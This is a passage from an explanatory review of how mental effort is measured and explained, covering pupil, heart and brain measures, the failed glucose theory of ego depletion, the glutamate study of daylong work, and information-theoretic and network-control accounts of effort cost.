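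In Brinkmann's study, heart rate variability, the small differences in time between one beat and the next, did not differ reliably between the easy and difficult tasks. Hack and colleagues cite a working-memory study in which it did change with demand, and a study of a conflict task similar to Stroop in which the pre-ejection period did not respond consistently. Emotional arousal, poor health and heat can also affect the heart. Researchers usually average the heart's responses over several minutes, whereas the pupil can show a change within a second or two, so the pupil is better suited to finding the moment when someone gives up.

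The sympathetic nerves also control sweating, which researchers measure through the skin's electrical conductance. Conductance rises during harder Stroop trials, but also with warmth, movement and emotion.

### Activity in the brain

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is near the front of the brain, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Researchers often study it with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. Hack and colleagues cite a study in which Stroop trials with more conflict produced more activity in this region.

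That activity on a brain scan does not show that the person was working hard. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe two proposals about the region, that it detects conflict and that it weighs the effort a task takes against the expected benefit. If it detects conflict, it could be active before the person starts trying harder. If it weighs effort against benefit, it could be active in someone who considers a hard task and decides not to do it. The region also responds to mistakes and pain.

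Pupil studies have the same problem. People handle a conflicting item better when the previous item also conflicted, presumably because they have already increased their cognitive control. Yet their pupils widen less on the second item. The pupil may therefore reflect detecting a conflict rather than the effort of dealing with it. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen think the result also fits an effort account, because people may detect a conflict and respond to it at nearly the same time.

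Pupil size and cingulate activity are not fully independent evidence of effort either. The cingulate cortex sends signals to the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells whose activity correlates closely with pupil size. If pupil size and cingulate activity rise in the same experiment, one may be partly causing the other.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Frontal midline theta, a rhythm of about four to eight cycles per second, is strongest over the middle of the front of the head. It tends to grow as people hold more in memory, but also after mistakes, surprising outcomes and conflict. An increase from the 1-back to the 3-back could therefore reflect harder thinking, more lures or more errors. EEG can follow changes within a fraction of a second, but it locates their source poorly, and sweat and muscle movement can distort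 it.

EEG can still be useful for detecting load. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen cite a study in which a computer program used EEG to tell high from low load on the N-back task with 80% accuracy, compared with 75% for pupil size. But a program can tell a hard task from an easy one without measuring effort, so the result does not show that it could detect that a person had stopped trying during a hard task.

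### What each measure captures

The bodily signals can be set beside the choices and ratings from the previous section:

| Measure | What it captures best | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Load up to a person's capacity, and probably exerted effort | Light, key presses, emotion, fatigue, age |
| Pre-ejection period and systolic blood pressure | Exerted effort, averaged over minutes | Arousal, health, age |
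| Skin conductance | General arousal during the task | Temperature, movement, emotion |
| Cingulate activity | Load and conflict | Mistakes, pain, weighing of rewards |
| Frontal midline theta | Load and the need for control | Mistakes, surprise, muscle movement |
| Ratings | Perceived effort | Context, wording, willingness to report |
| Choices and wage requests | Effort cost | Value placed on money, fear of failing, context |
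| Performance | Effort and ability combined | Skill, strategy, practice |

These measures sometimes agree. Hack and colleagues cite a study in which people squeezed a handgrip, and their pupils widened more when they reported more effort. The evidence for mental tasks is more mixed. In *Objective Versus Subjective Effort in Schizophrenia*, researchers measured pupil dilation in 54 people while they remembered four digits, and also asked how hard they had tried and how easy they had found the task. Neither answer predicted dilation. But the sample was small, and everyone could remember at least four digits, so the task may have been too easy for a link to appear.

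*Task Related Effort Electrodermal Activity as an Indicator of Boredom* separates the effort of coping with difficulty from the effort of putting up with boredom. During an easy Stroop task, skin conductance was higher when people reported more boredom-related effort and lower when they reported more difficulty-related effort. During a hard version, skin conductance was related to neither. If this holds up, a single effort rating could hide the opposite relationships that the two kinds of effort have with skin conductance during easy tasks.

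When van der Wel and van Steenbergen wrote their review, it was still unclear whether pupil and heart measurements agree. Ratings and choices can also differ, as they did in the study of women with anorexia nervosa.

Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them, so a weak correlation does not prove that they capture different things. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly consistent measure. Two measures of exactly the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.5, will correlate at only about 0.5. Opposite relationships, like those for boredom and difficulty, are harder to explain by noise, although they come from a single study.

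Anyone who wants one number for effort therefore has to decide which quantity they need. To find out whether someone stopped trying before submitting an answer to a knapsack problem, a researcher could record their pupils or heart during the attempt and compare the result with the same person's response to easier and harder problems. To set a penalty on a machine's effort, a designer would need evidence from choices, because the penalty has to be comparable with reward. The designer couldn't work out from a 0.3 mm widening of the pupil how much reward would make the work worthwhile. Averaging several measures wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who finds a task very hard and has given up may report high effort and show a weak heart response, and the average would suggest moderate effort.

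## The glucose hypothesis and why it failed

For several years, psychologists who believed that hard thinking uses up a fuel most often proposed glucose, the sugar that blood carries to the brain and muscles.

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that every act of self-control draws on the same limited resource, so using self-control on one task leaves less of the resource for the next. Psychologists call this ego depletion. Self-control in this research means overriding an impulse, a habit or an emotion, which makes it largely the same as cognitive control. Baumeister's group compared the resource to strength or energy but did not say what it was. In 2007 Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues reported nine studies in *Self-control relies on glucose as a limited energy source* and concluded that the resource was glucose.

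Ego depletion could be real even if it has nothing to do with glucose. But if using self-control on one task doesn't affect self-control on the next, the glucose hypothesis has no effect to explain.

### Two tasks in a row

In most experiments on ego depletion, people do two tasks in a row. Half start with a task that requires self-control, and the rest start with a similar task that requires little or none. Everyone then does the same second task, which also requires self-control. If the first group does worse on it, the researchers conclude that using self-control had an after-effect.

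*Testing the Glucose Hypothesis among Capuchin Monkeys* describes the earliest of these experiments, in which people watched an emotional film and then took a handgrip stamina test. Those told to control their emotions during the film did worse on the test. Controlling emotions doesn't tire the hand, so the two tasks seemed to draw on something in common.

The design can detect an after-effect, but it can't show what causes it. People who have just done something tedious may have less of a resource left, or they may feel that they have already done enough for the experimenter.

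By 2010 a large literature seemed to support the idea. Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 83 studies in a meta-analysis and found a medium-to-large effect. Of the 198 results, 196 pointed in the predicted direction, which is suspiciously consistent for small experiments on human behavior. Lange, Seer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Turn It All You Want* that Dewitte and colleagues had reported that people did worse on the final task only when it differed from the opening one. This does not fit the idea of a shared fuel, which should run down whichever task uses it, although practice might hide a decline when the tasks are the same.

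### What the glucose studies reported

Gailliot and colleagues reported that blood glucose fell after a task that required self-control, but not after a comparable task that did not. They also reported that people with lower glucose after the first task did worse on the next one, and that a glucose drink between the tasks removed this impairment while an artificially sweetened drink did not.

In the first study, people who had not eaten for three hours watched a short film with common words in the bottom corner of the screen. Half of them had to avoid looking at the words, and their blood glucose fell further from before the film to after it than the other half's did. Four small later studies, with 12 to 23 people each, used a similar procedure without asking people to fast, then added a final task to see whether glucose predicted performance on it. In the last three studies, people had a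 drink containing either glucose or Splenda, an artificial sweetener.

The hypothesis was attractive because it made ego depletion much easier to test. If the depleted resource was glucose, researchers could measure it with a drop of blood and replenish it with lemonade. Physiologists already knew a good deal about how the brain uses glucose.

### How much energy hard thinking takes

Kurzban (2010), in *Does the Brain Consume Additional Glucose During Self-Control Tasks?*, worked out how much extra fuel a self-control task could plausibly require. The whole brain uses about a quarter of a food calorie per minute, or some 360 calories a day. The extra energy for a task is roughly:

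extra calories = fractional increase in the brain's energy use × minutes × 0.25

If a five-minute task raised the energy use of the entire brain by 1%, the extra energy would be 0.01 × 5 minutes × 0.25 calories per minute, or 0.0125 calories. Kurzban then applied a 10% increase, which researchers occasionally see in single regions, to the whole brain. That gives 0.125 calories, about a tenth of a Tic Tac. The packet of Splenda in the drink that was meant to contain no fuel has about 3 calories, because the manufacturer adds a little carbohydrate to the sweetener.

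Later estimates are also small. In a 2025 review, Sharna Jamadar and colleagues estimated that demanding, goal-directed thinking raises the brain's energy use about 5% above its resting level. By the same formula, an hour of such thinking uses an extra 0.75 calories.

Kurzban also describes a more direct test, in which Madsen and colleagues compared glucose levels in blood entering and leaving the brain. They made this comparison 41 times before, during and after a ten-minute card-sorting task that requires people to work out a changing rule. The difference stayed the same, so the brain did not seem to take up more glucose while people worked.

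These numbers are for the whole brain, and a small region could run short while the total hardly changed. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy*, a more sympathetic review, argues that some critics relied on mistaken accounts of glucose in the brain, but it also rejects the claim that self-control uses an unusually large amount of energy. Extra glucose has improved memory and attention in many experiments, and it seems to affect self-control in much the same way. That is a reason to think glucose matters for thinking in general, but it does not support the idea that self-control drains it.

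Kurzban also points out that vigorous exercise burns far more glucose than any mental task. If self-control used glucose as fuel, exercise should ruin it, yet exercise tends to improve performance on the Stroop task. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the liver releases more glucose during exercise. The level in the blood need not fall, and a defender of the hypothesis could say that self-control depends on that level.

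Blood glucose sometimes drops during hard mental work. In one study with 11 people, it fell during five minutes of counting backwards in sevens. That task also raises the heart rate by about ten beats a minute, so the rest of the body may have used the glucose. Fairclough and Houston gave people 45 minutes of either matching or conflicting Stroop items and found a larger drop with the conflicting ones. But performance did not get worse, which is odd if the task was using up a resource people needed. When Marcora and colleagues tried a different 45-minute task, glucose did not fall relative to a comparison group.

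### Re-examining the blood measurements

Glucose can explain ego depletion only if it falls when people use self-control. Kurzban asked Gailliot for the data to check whether it does. Gailliot replied that the data from the first study had become corrupted, but he sent the rest.

In the four studies where people had not fasted, Gailliot and colleagues used each person's drop in glucose to predict later performance. They did not report whether glucose dropped on average, because people might still have been digesting food. Kurzban replied that if digestion hid the effect of the task, the drop could not be used to predict performance either. When he ran the missing comparison, average glucose had not fallen reliably in any of the four studies. Some people's levels rose and others' fell, with the changes spread around zero.

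These samples were small enough to miss a modest drop. The bigger problem is that the published analysis looked at how much glucose people lost. If glucose is a fuel, performance should depend on how much they have left, and someone who starts with a lot and loses a little has more left than someone who starts with little and loses none. Kurzban compares the analysis to judging a phone by how much charge it recently lost rather than by how much remains.

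That leaves the first study, in which glucose fell among people who had fasted. Kurzban noticed that this group started at 107.1 milligrams per decilitre, compared with an average of 103.0 across the studies. A group that starts unusually high by chance will probably drift back toward the average, whatever its members do.

In 2009, Dvorak and Simons provided better evidence for a drop in blood glucose. They tested 180 people who had fasted for three hours and asked some of them to suppress their emotions during films. Glucose fell from 97 to 92 in the people who suppressed their emotions and from 98 to 95 in the others. So self-control may slightly lower blood glucose in people who have not eaten, although suppressing emotion could do this by affecting the body rather than by making the brain work harder. Most ego depletion experiments did not ask people to fast, so this result can't explain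 them.

Later work with better equipment did not find the drop in glucose. Boyle, Lawton and colleagues (2016), in *No Effects of Ingesting or Rinsing Sucrose on Depleted Self-Control Performance*, tested 40 adults aged 50 to 65 after an overnight fast. They analysed repeated finger-prick samples in a laboratory machine and fitted ten participants with a monitor that took a reading every five minutes. Nine minutes of watching a rapid stream of digits for rare targets had no consistent effect on glucose.

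### Too many successes

The original studies' results are also statistically implausible. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Small experiments have low power, so a series of them should include some failures even if the theory is right. If each of nine studies had 60% power, the chance that all nine would succeed would be about 1% (0.6⁹). For a 50% chance of nine successes, each study would need about 93% power.

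Gailliot and colleagues reported nine studies, and all nine supported the hypothesis. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack calculated in 2012 that, given the studies' sizes and effects, the chance of all nine succeeding was less than 1%. He also found that the smallest studies had the largest effects. We would expect this if researchers tend to publish small studies only when chance has made the effect look big.

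In *The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower*, Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2016) applied a method called p-curve analysis to the wider literature. A p value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p value is below .05. Significant p values are spread evenly between 0 and .05 if there is no effect, so about half fall below .025, whereas most should be very small if the effect is real.

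Vadillo and colleagues collected 38 results from 19 articles on glucose and self-control. Of the 28 that were significant, 14 had p values below .025 and 14 had p values above it, which is what we would expect if glucose did nothing. They also found that if the effect were real but the experiments were so small that each had only a one-in-three chance of detecting it, the p values should still have clustered closer to zero than they did.

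Two of Gailliot's nine results, with p values of .058 and .085, are significant only under the more lenient one-sided test that the original article used.

This method can't show that every glucose study is wrong. Vadillo and colleagues say a few of the studies may have picked up small, real effects that biases in the others obscure. The method also doesn't show why the p values look as they do, since researchers could get this pattern by leaving out failed studies, by reporting only the best of several analyses, or both.

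### Drinking sugar and spitting it out

Some evidence against the fuel idea came from people who did not swallow the sugar. Molden and colleagues asked 31 students to do a Stroop task, swish a solution around their mouths for five seconds, and do the task again. Those who used a carbohydrate solution got faster on the conflicting items. Sanders and colleagues (2012) had 51 students rinse with lemonade during the task, and the students were faster on these items when the lemonade contained glucose instead of Splenda. *The sweet taste of success*, by Hagger and Chatzisarantis, reported five experiments in which a glucose rinse helped people only if they had just done a depleting task.

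A five-second rinse gives the brain no useful amount of fuel, so if it helps, the sugar must be working as a signal, perhaps by activating brain regions involved in reward. Kurzban describes supporting evidence from exercise research, where rinsing with glucose improved cyclists' performance but infusing it directly into the blood did not.

These experiments were small, and the p values in Vadillo and colleagues' list are mostly between .01 and .05. Attempts to repeat the finding have largely failed. Boyle and colleagues had each of their 40 participants both drink and rinse, with sugar on some visits and sweetener on others. Sugar did not improve performance on a task that required switching between rules, whether participants drank it or rinsed with it. They did slightly better after rinsing than after drinking, but the difference was not statistically reliable and did not depend on whether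 the solution contained sugar. However, the researchers waited more than twenty minutes before testing, to give swallowed sugar time to reach the blood, so a brief signal from the mouth might have faded.

Chandler, McGowan and colleagues (2020), in *Carbohydrate mouth rinse has no effects on behavioral or neuroelectric indices*, had 50 students rinse with a carbohydrate solution and a placebo on different days, and started the tests one minute after each rinse. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew which solution was which. The carbohydrate did not improve finger-tapping speed, sustained attention or the ability to ignore distracting letters. On the letter task, students became slower after the carbohydrate and did not change after the placebo. Chandler and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for repeating the Stroop task, because people learn tricks such as blurring their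 vision so that they can't read the words.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis had found a benefit only in depleted people, and the students in that experiment had not done a task chosen to deplete them. But the students had already spent nearly half an hour on the tests before they rinsed, and if that doesn't count as depletion, it is hard to see why a few minutes of ignoring words on a screen should.

The dispute over rinsing hardly matters for the fuel account. If rinsing the mouth with sugar works, then sugar can help without supplying energy. If it doesn't, there is one fewer argument against the fuel account, but no new evidence for it.

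The results for drinking sugar have also failed to hold up. Lange and colleagues gave 70 students 450 trials of pressing a key for red circles and holding back for green ones. The students then drank 7 Up or its sugar-free version, waited at least ten minutes for the sugar to reach their blood, and played Tetris. Tetris players can clear single lines immediately for a few points or wait and risk more for a larger score, so Lange and colleagues took a high share of single lines as a sign of poor self-control. The sugar raised average blood glucose to 130 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 86 in the other group, but the share of single lines was almost the same, at 54.4% with sugar and 54.7% without.

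Tetris is an unusual test of self-control, and the prizes offered for the best scores may have hidden some depletion. Lange and colleagues had no group that skipped the depleting task, so they could not show that the task had reduced anyone's self-control. But the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a glucose benefit as large as the one the earlier meta-analysis had reported.

Vadillo and colleagues list other failures, including a replication by the Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. The original study had found that sugary lemonade changed how people made decisions after a self-control task. The replication tested more people and found no effect (p = .54). *Beliefs about willpower determine the impact of glucose on self control* (Job and colleagues, 2013) did find a benefit from glucose, but only in people who believed willpower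 was limited, which suggests that metabolism was not responsible.

### Testing ego depletion in many laboratories

Critics of the glucose studies left open whether using self-control on one task affects the next. To find out, groups of laboratories agreed in advance on a procedure and an analysis and committed to publishing the result whatever it was. This prevents the selective reporting that probably inflated the effects reported in earlier studies.

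These projects report the effect as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A d of 0.5 is a medium effect.

Martin Hagger, who had led the favourable meta-analysis, also led the first large test, in which 23 laboratories studied 2,141 people and found an effect size of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. In *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2016) asked whether this result was the end of the theory.

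A single failure could come from a poor choice of tasks. Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing collaborator of Baumeister's, led a further test with two procedures, and each laboratory used one of them. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports the results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The effect was 0.06, which again was not significant. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had used self-control would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

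Vohs and colleagues also compared the prediction that there is no effect with the prediction that the effect is probably around 0.3, which is still well below the size in the old meta-analysis. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect. This is moderate evidence against an effect of about 0.3, but it doesn't rule out one of 0.06.

Also in 2021, Junhua Dang and colleagues reported the most favourable result of the large tests. They used the Stroop task to deplete people's self-control and the antisaccade task to measure the effect. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect size was 0.10, which was statistically significant.

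Although the three verdicts differ, the estimates are all small and positive, so the effect of a short laboratory task probably lies between zero and about 0.1. An experimenter would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. Most of the published studies had a few dozen, so if the effect is this small, their frequent successes required a great deal of luck or selective reporting.

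### From running out to holding back

Defenders of ego depletion have changed the theory in response to some of these problems. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review, reports that Baumeister and Vohs no longer think the brain runs out of glucose during self-control. They now think ego depletion reflects "the attempt to conserve what remains of the resource", so a person who has used some of it becomes more careful with the rest before it runs out. Baumeister and colleagues still defended ego depletion in a 2024 article, which emphasised conservation and kept a link to the body's energy supply.

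This version can better explain why paying people can remove the depletion effect, since a large enough reward may be worth using some of the reserve. It can also explain reports that rinsing the mouth with a sugary drink helps, if a sweet taste signals that more fuel is coming and people can stop saving. Because pay can loosen it, the limit in this version is closer to an effort price than to an effort cap.

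The change makes the theory harder to test. A person who tries less hard to conserve a resource looks just like one who is bored or thinks the task isn't worth the effort. To tell them apart, we would need to identify the resource and show that people ease off as it falls. Glucose was the only specific candidate that the theory's supporters had measured. The calculations of the brain's energy use put the amount at stake at about a tenth of a Tic Tac, so there is little reason to conserve it, just as there is little risk of running out.

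### What the evidence rules out

The evidence rules out blood glucose as the fuel that a few minutes of self-control uses up, but glucose may still affect thinking. Hack and colleagues cite a study in which people with higher glucose did better at retrieving words, and Kurzban cites a review that found clear benefits for verbal memory. The brain needs glucose, but the body normally keeps it well supplied. Kurzban also cites researchers who suspect that a healthy person would have to go without food for several days before their thinking suffered much.

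Researchers still disagree about whether effort on one task carries over to the next. Dang and colleagues found a small effect, and Vohs and colleagues found one of 0.08 when they added back participants excluded under their planned rules. Vohs and colleagues also found a larger effect in people who reported more fatigue. These analyses were exploratory, so they do little more than justify another experiment. Hack and colleagues report that researchers still debate how far any limited resource explains effort.

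Long periods of mental work do make people tired. But the experiments on ego depletion mostly tested the after-effect of a few minutes of self-control, so a near-zero result is weak evidence about someone who has been solving difficult problems for hours. That person may well want to stop, and may think less hard if they carry on, but a shortage of blood glucose is unlikely to be the reason.

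## Costs in brain chemistry, information and network structure

Researchers have also proposed physical explanations for why people avoid hard thinking, none of which requires a resource to run out. Hard thinking may leave a by-product that the brain has to clear. People may avoid it because it takes the brain far from its habits, or because the brain's wiring makes some patterns of activity difficult to reach. Evolution may have limited how much energy neurons use.

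### A working day of hard or easy tasks

In 2016 the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd proposed that using cognitive control produces waste. He suggested the waste was beta-amyloid, a protein fragment that also builds up in Alzheimer's disease. If the waste is harmful, an aversion to effort could protect people by stopping them from producing it faster than the brain can remove it.

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, tested a similar idea involving a different chemical. They had 40 people in Paris work on letter tasks for six and a quarter hours. The 24 people in the hard group did the 3-back and a task in which the rule for judging letters changed 12 times in every 24 letters. The 16 people in the easy group did the 1-back and the same letter-judging task with only one rule change. Both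 groups earned money for accuracy, up to about €50 for getting 90% right.

After every 24 letters, people made four choices between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback was a wait of up to a year, half an hour of the rule-switching task after the experiment, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of winning nothing. That morning, the researchers had found the smaller sum that each person considered just as good as each €50 offer. People therefore chose the smaller sum about half the time at the start of the day, and any shift from that rate would show that their preferences had changed. The researchers carried out one randomly picked choice of each type, so the choices had real consequences.

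Accuracy stayed above 80% in both groups. Over the day, accuracy fell slightly and ratings of fatigue rose, by about the same amount in each group. But only the hard group moved toward the options with smaller drawbacks (p = .02 for the difference between the groups over the day). The shift appeared when the drawback was waiting, mental effort or physical effort, but not when it was risk. The hard group's pupils also widened less and less during the choices, which suggests the group was putting less effort into deciding.

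Wiehler and colleagues explain this as a rise in effort cost. Using cognitive control was still worthwhile in the letter tasks, where each correct answer earned money. Thinking carefully about a choice had a less clear benefit, so people did less of it. Waiting and working also require cognitive control, whereas accepting a risk doesn't. The easy group spent as long in the experiment, so boredom and the passing of time are unlikely explanations. However, people who have worked hard all day may feel they deserve a treat, which would also make them prefer to get money now and avoid cycling.

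The experiment followed one that the same laboratory published in 2016. In that earlier study, a day of hard tasks made people's choices more impulsive without affecting their performance, according to slides that Mathias Pessiglione, one of the researchers, presented at the Collège de France (2024). The tasks also reduced activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region toward the front and side of the brain that people use for cognitive control, but functional MRI could not show why.

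### Measuring glutamate

To look for a cause, Wiehler and colleagues used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the amounts of chemicals in a block of brain tissue from the signals their atoms give off in a scanner. They focused mainly on glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another. Neurons need glutamate inside the cell, but too much outside can damage them.

The researchers scanned a block of 35 by 25 by 15 millimetres in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, and another of the same size in the primary visual cortex, during the first, third and fifth of the day's five sessions. Both groups looked at letters all day, so the visual cortex was active in both. If cognitive control makes glutamate build up, the buildup should appear only in the prefrontal cortex of the hard group.

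In the last session, the hard group had more prefrontal glutamate, measured relative to the reference chemical creatine, than the easy group (p = .03). Glutamate in the visual cortex did not differ between the groups. Wiehler and colleagues say that the prefrontal difference came mainly from a fall in the easy group, which they had not expected. They describe the level in the hard group as steady or slightly increasing. In a popular account quoted by Bownds (2022), the hard group's glutamate instead "rose by about 8%".

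They argue that waste could still explain this pattern if the brain clears glutamate while it builds up. In their model, the change from one moment to the next is roughly:

next level = current level − c × current level + a × activity

Here c is the fraction the brain clears in each step and a is the amount a unit of activity adds. Suppose the level starts at 1, the brain clears 20% in each step, hard work adds 0.2 and easy work adds 0.1. The hard group stays at 1, because the brain clears as much as the work adds. The easy group falls to 0.9, then 0.82, then about 0.76. So the result fits the waste account if both groups began the day with a lot of glutamate. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that getting used to the scanner and its instructions might have raised glutamate at the start. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and they did not scan anyone before the tasks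 began.

A second measurement was closer to the prediction. The researchers estimated how freely glutamate and a related chemical, glutamine, moved through the tissue. Movement increased over the day in the hard group's prefrontal cortex, but not in the easy group or the visual cortex. Molecules move more freely outside cells than inside them, so the increase could mean that more glutamate had left the cells. People with larger increases also shifted more toward low-cost choices (a correlation of 0.43, p = .039). The correlation between choices and the amount of glutamate was 0.30, which was not significant.

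### Is it waste?

Harald Möller, a specialist in magnetic resonance, argued in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (2022) that the glutamate outside cells is far too scarce to explain these results. He put the difference between the groups at about 10%. Brain tissue contains roughly 10 millimoles of glutamate per litre, nearly all of it inside cells, so a 10% difference is about 1 millimole per litre. The space between cells takes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if the extra glutamate had all collected there, its concentration would have been about 5 millimoles per litre, around a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes.

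Möller also calculated that if every synapse released its stored glutamate at once, the amount a scanner can detect would rise by only 0.15%. A smaller build-up outside cells could still matter, but these scans could not have detected it. For the same reason, he does not think the faster movement of glutamate and glutamine shows that glutamate has left the cells. The change may come from glutamine, which is not toxic.

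Glutamate also takes part in the reactions that supply cells with energy, and its level can rise when a brain region works harder. Möller suggests that the easy tasks became automatic during the day, so the prefrontal cortex needed less energy and its glutamate fell. That would explain the fall in the easy group without involving waste. Wiehler and colleagues anticipate one version of this objection. In their earlier study, prefrontal activity fell during a day of hard work, so if glutamate simply followed activity, it should have fallen in the hard group too. But the two studies scanned different people, and the later one did not measure activity.

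It is also unclear whether anything accumulates over a whole day. Möller notes that in other experiments, rises of up to about 10% during sustained stimulation disappeared within minutes. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which the brain's activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one.

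Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the glutamate result. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask somewhat different questions:

- *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* used a stronger scanner to study differences between people. In a region near the middle of the frontal cortex, people with more lactate and aspartate were more averse to mental effort. Glutamate had an inverted-U relationship with effort, so people with moderate levels exerted the most. More glutamate therefore does not always go with less effort, although this says little about what happens within one person over a day.
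- Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, disrupted part of the lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation. People then discounted rewards for mental effort more steeply, but a model of their choices also suggested that they became less fatigued as the effort added up. We would expect less fatigue if activity in this region leaves something behind. The experiment could not show what that something is.
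- *Neural fatigue by passive induction* reports that exposing people to the same stimuli over and over can tire the brain networks that respond to them, even when people make no effort. If so, fatigue may not be special to cognitive control, and the waste account would need to explain why the visual cortex did not change in the Paris study.

Researchers have proposed other possible causes of mental fatigue, including adenosine, a chemical whose effects caffeine blocks. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, which Baumeister co-wrote in 2019, instead attributes mental fatigue mainly to weaker connections within the brain networks that people use for control. CNRS's *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2026), which summarises a February 2026 seminar, still favours potentially toxic by-products as the explanation, but says the field lacks a mature theory after more than a century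 of study.

The Paris study is reasonable evidence that a day of hard thinking makes people less willing to wait or work for a reward, but weak evidence that glutamate is the reason. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that the substance the brain regulates might be something linked to glutamate. Möller thinks their other hypothesis, that the prefrontal cortex exhausts some local resource, is still plausible.

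### Effort as distance from a habit

By-products could explain why the cost of effort rises over a day, but not why the first conflicting item in a Stroop task takes more effort than reading a word. In 2019 Alexandre Zénon, Oleg Solopchuk and Giovanni Pezzulo proposed that the cost depends on how much information the brain needs to move from its starting expectations to the response the task requires. They measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities.

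Let P(x) be the probability of response x by default, and Q(x) its probability once the person has taken the task into account. The divergence is:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × log₂[Q(x) ÷ P(x)]

The sum runs over all the possible responses, and the result is in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

Suppose that on seeing the word "red" in green ink, a person would by default say "red" 90% of the time and "green" 10% of the time. The task requires something close to the reverse, so say that they aim to answer "red" 10% of the time and "green" 90% of the time. Then:

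D = 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = −0.32 + 2.85 ≈ 2.5 bits

If they simply follow the habit, Q is the same as P, both logarithms are zero, and the cost is zero.

| Default (red / green) | Probabilities after control (red / green) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 0 bits |
| 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 0.7 bits |
| 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 2.5 bits |
| 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 0.1 bits |
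| 99 / 1 | 1 / 99 | 6.5 bits |

The cost depends on the strength of the habit as well as on what the task requires. A child just learning to read has only a weak habit of reading the word, which should be easier to suppress. Practice at naming ink colours should also lower the cost, by making "green" a more likely default. The divergence puts automatic and controlled processing in the Stroop task on a common scale, where automatic responses have a cost close to zero.

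The information needed to choose a response also grows with the number of options. Someone who starts with no preference needs 1 bit to pick the right response from two and 3 bits to pick it from eight. Otto and colleagues explain that the theory therefore predicts that tasks with many possible responses will take more effort, which they connect to people's slower responses in such tasks.

We can also work out what someone would do if they weighed this cost against a reward. Suppose that a correct "green" earns R points and each bit subtracts one point. The best odds of saying "green" are then 2^R times the default odds. If the default odds are 1 to 9, a reward of 3 points raises them to 8 to 9, so the person says "green" 47% of the time. A reward of 6 points raises them to 64 to 9, or 88%. With an information cost like this, larger rewards would lead people to override a habit more reliably.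 Designers can penalise an AI in the same way for departing from its default behavior.

The theory assumes that moving further from the default uses more energy in the brain. Its supporters base this on evidence that neurons use energy efficiently when they transmit information. But Otto and colleagues point out that the divergence can only approximate the energy used, because two changes of the same size in bits may involve different types of belief, which the brain may store in different ways.

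It is also hard to see why all information should take effort to process. An unexpected photograph in a newspaper changes what we believe about the page, probably by many bits, but seeing it takes no noticeable effort. The theory seems to need a rule for which changes in belief require effort. Researchers also have to measure the default separately, for example from what people do when they must answer very quickly. Otherwise, they could explain any result by choosing a suitable default afterwards.

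### Hard-to-reach brain states

Network control theory comes from engineering, where people use it to work out how to steer a system such as a power grid by acting on some of its parts. Researchers who apply it to the brain treat each region as a node in a network, and define a brain state as the pattern of activity across all the nodes at one moment. They map the connections with a type of MRI that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, then calculate how much input is needed to move the brain from one state to another.

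The usual model is:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the list of activity levels at time t, A describes how activity spreads along the connections, u(t) is the input, and B determines which regions receive it. The control energy is the sum of the squared inputs over time.

The brain's wiring makes some patterns of activity persist and others fade quickly. If a pattern keeps 90% of its strength at each step without any input, the brain has to add 0.1 per step to hold it at a strength of 1. The energy is the square of that input, or 0.01. If a pattern keeps only 20%, the brain has to add 0.8 per step, for an energy of 0.64, which is 64 times as much. On this account, automatic processing uses patterns that are easy to reach and hold, and controlled processing uses the difficult ones.

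The ability of a region to push the brain into difficult states is its modal controllability. For region i, it is:

φᵢ = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ²) vᵢⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the share of its strength that pattern j keeps at each step, and vᵢⱼ is how strongly region i takes part in that pattern. With the two patterns above, the term in brackets is 0.19 for the lasting one and 0.96 for the fading one. A region with squared weights of 0.9 on the fading pattern and 0.1 on the lasting one scores about 0.88. With those weights swapped, it scores about 0.27. Average controllability instead measures how many states a region can reach easily.

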